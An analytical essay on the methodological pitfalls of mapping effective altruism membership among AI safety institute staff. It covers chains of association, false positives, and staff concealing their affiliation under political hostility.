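In autumn 2026 the writer of the Substack newsletter DataRepublican announced a map of the effective altruism network. The announcement describes effective altruists as people who tend to value lives equally across places and generations, leave theology aside, have a scientific or technical bent, and are often neurodivergent. These traits may describe many members, but they can't be used to decide who belongs on the map, because they would also describe many software engineers who have never heard of the movement.

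A map of this kind is useful for a staff count only if its maker states what counts as a link. LittleSis, a public database of connections among powerful Americans, is better designed. Peixoto's *LittleSis network of power* describes twelve categories of link, including positions, memberships, donations, family and social ties, with each link assigned to one category. Many entries also have dates, and donation links show who gave the money and who received it.

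A researcher could use the dated positions in a database like that for the employment count. For the strict count, they would still need a quotation from each person, since someone else may have entered that person's membership. Without categories, a user cannot tell a director of an EA charity from someone who once had dinner with its founder.

Most false positives come from following a chain of more than one link. Burns, for example, worked for Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism. Each link is true, but together they are no evidence of what Burns believes. The same chain would connect everyone who has ever worked at Anthropic to the movement.

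It is just as easy to build chains of association from funding. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) linked Biden officials to Anthropic through their ties to a non-profit whose funder was also a major investor in the company. The Stanford Review noted that Anthropic was the largest contributor on the 2025–26 campaign list of Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman. Obernolte has called for a law to make the US centre permanent. Treating donations as membership would therefore link effective altruism to the centre through Anthropic and Obernolte, even if none of the centre's staff were effective altruists.

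The number of people on a map grows quickly with each step along the links between them. If a mapmaker starts with 20 people who openly belong to effective altruism, and each person leads to ten new ones, the first step adds 200 people and the second adds 2,000, which matches the lower end of Ryan Kidd's estimate for the entire AI safety field. Growth would be slower in practice because real networks overlap. But nearly all the authors in the students' study of AI safety papers belonged to one connected network, so a mapmaker who followed the links far enough would include almost everyone.

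A two-step rule can wrongly include more people than it correctly identifies. If 10 of an institute's 100 staff were effective altruists, the rule might identify 9 of them but also include 45 of the other 90. The map would then show 54 people, and five-sixths of them would not be effective altruists. Checking each link for accuracy would not fix this low specificity, because every link could be real.

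Chains can still be useful as leads. A researcher may learn from a grant or a shared employer where to look for a person's own statement or job history, but it is a mistake to record the link as a finding without checking further.

### Reasons to hide or drop the label

Public hostility gives staff at the US centre good reason to keep quiet about any connection with effective altruism. Officials in the president's administration have called the movement dangerous, and a director has lost his post, reportedly because of a former employer. In the Associated Press report *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), two former officials asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. They were discussing whom the centre reports to, and their caution shows that people close to the centre expect retaliation even for disclosures less sensitive than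 a link to effective altruism.

The strict count can fall even when nobody leaves, if staff hide their ties to the movement. Suppose 20 of an institute's 100 staff belong to the movement and 12 have said so publicly. If five of the 12 delete their statements, the strict count falls from 12% to 7%, while the true share stays at 20%. A researcher with dated copies of the old pages could still find all 12, but would not know whether the five had changed their minds or only become more careful.

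Some of them may have changed their minds, and others may never have regarded the movement as an identity. Shanil Wijesinghe, who attended an effective altruism conference in New York in October 2026, told Agence France-Presse that effective altruism was "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", according to Khaleej Times. Someone with that view could share most of the movement's ideas and honestly decline the label.

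Dario Amodei denies that he belongs to the movement, but The Standard's *Effective Altruism* describes his personal and professional circle as "entwined" with it, so his denial is similarly hard to interpret from outside. Critics may suspect that such denials are tactical. But if a coder treats a denial as a sign of concealment, both admitting and denying membership count as evidence of belonging, and nobody can show that they are outside the movement.

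The pressure is probably weaker in Britain, because the UK institute's staff do not work for the administration that is attacking effective altruism. This could distort a comparison between the two countries. For example, if a fifth of the staff at each institute were effective altruists but US staff felt less safe saying so, the strict count might include 12 of 100 people at the UK institute (12%) and only 2 of 30 at the US centre (about 7%).

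Hostility may also make some people outside government more open about their ties to effective altruism. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Agence France-Presse that he saw the scrutiny as a chance to explain the movement, because "people are curious to learn about us now". If effective altruists at charities and companies speak up while those in government stay silent, public statements will understate how common they are in government compared with charities and companies.
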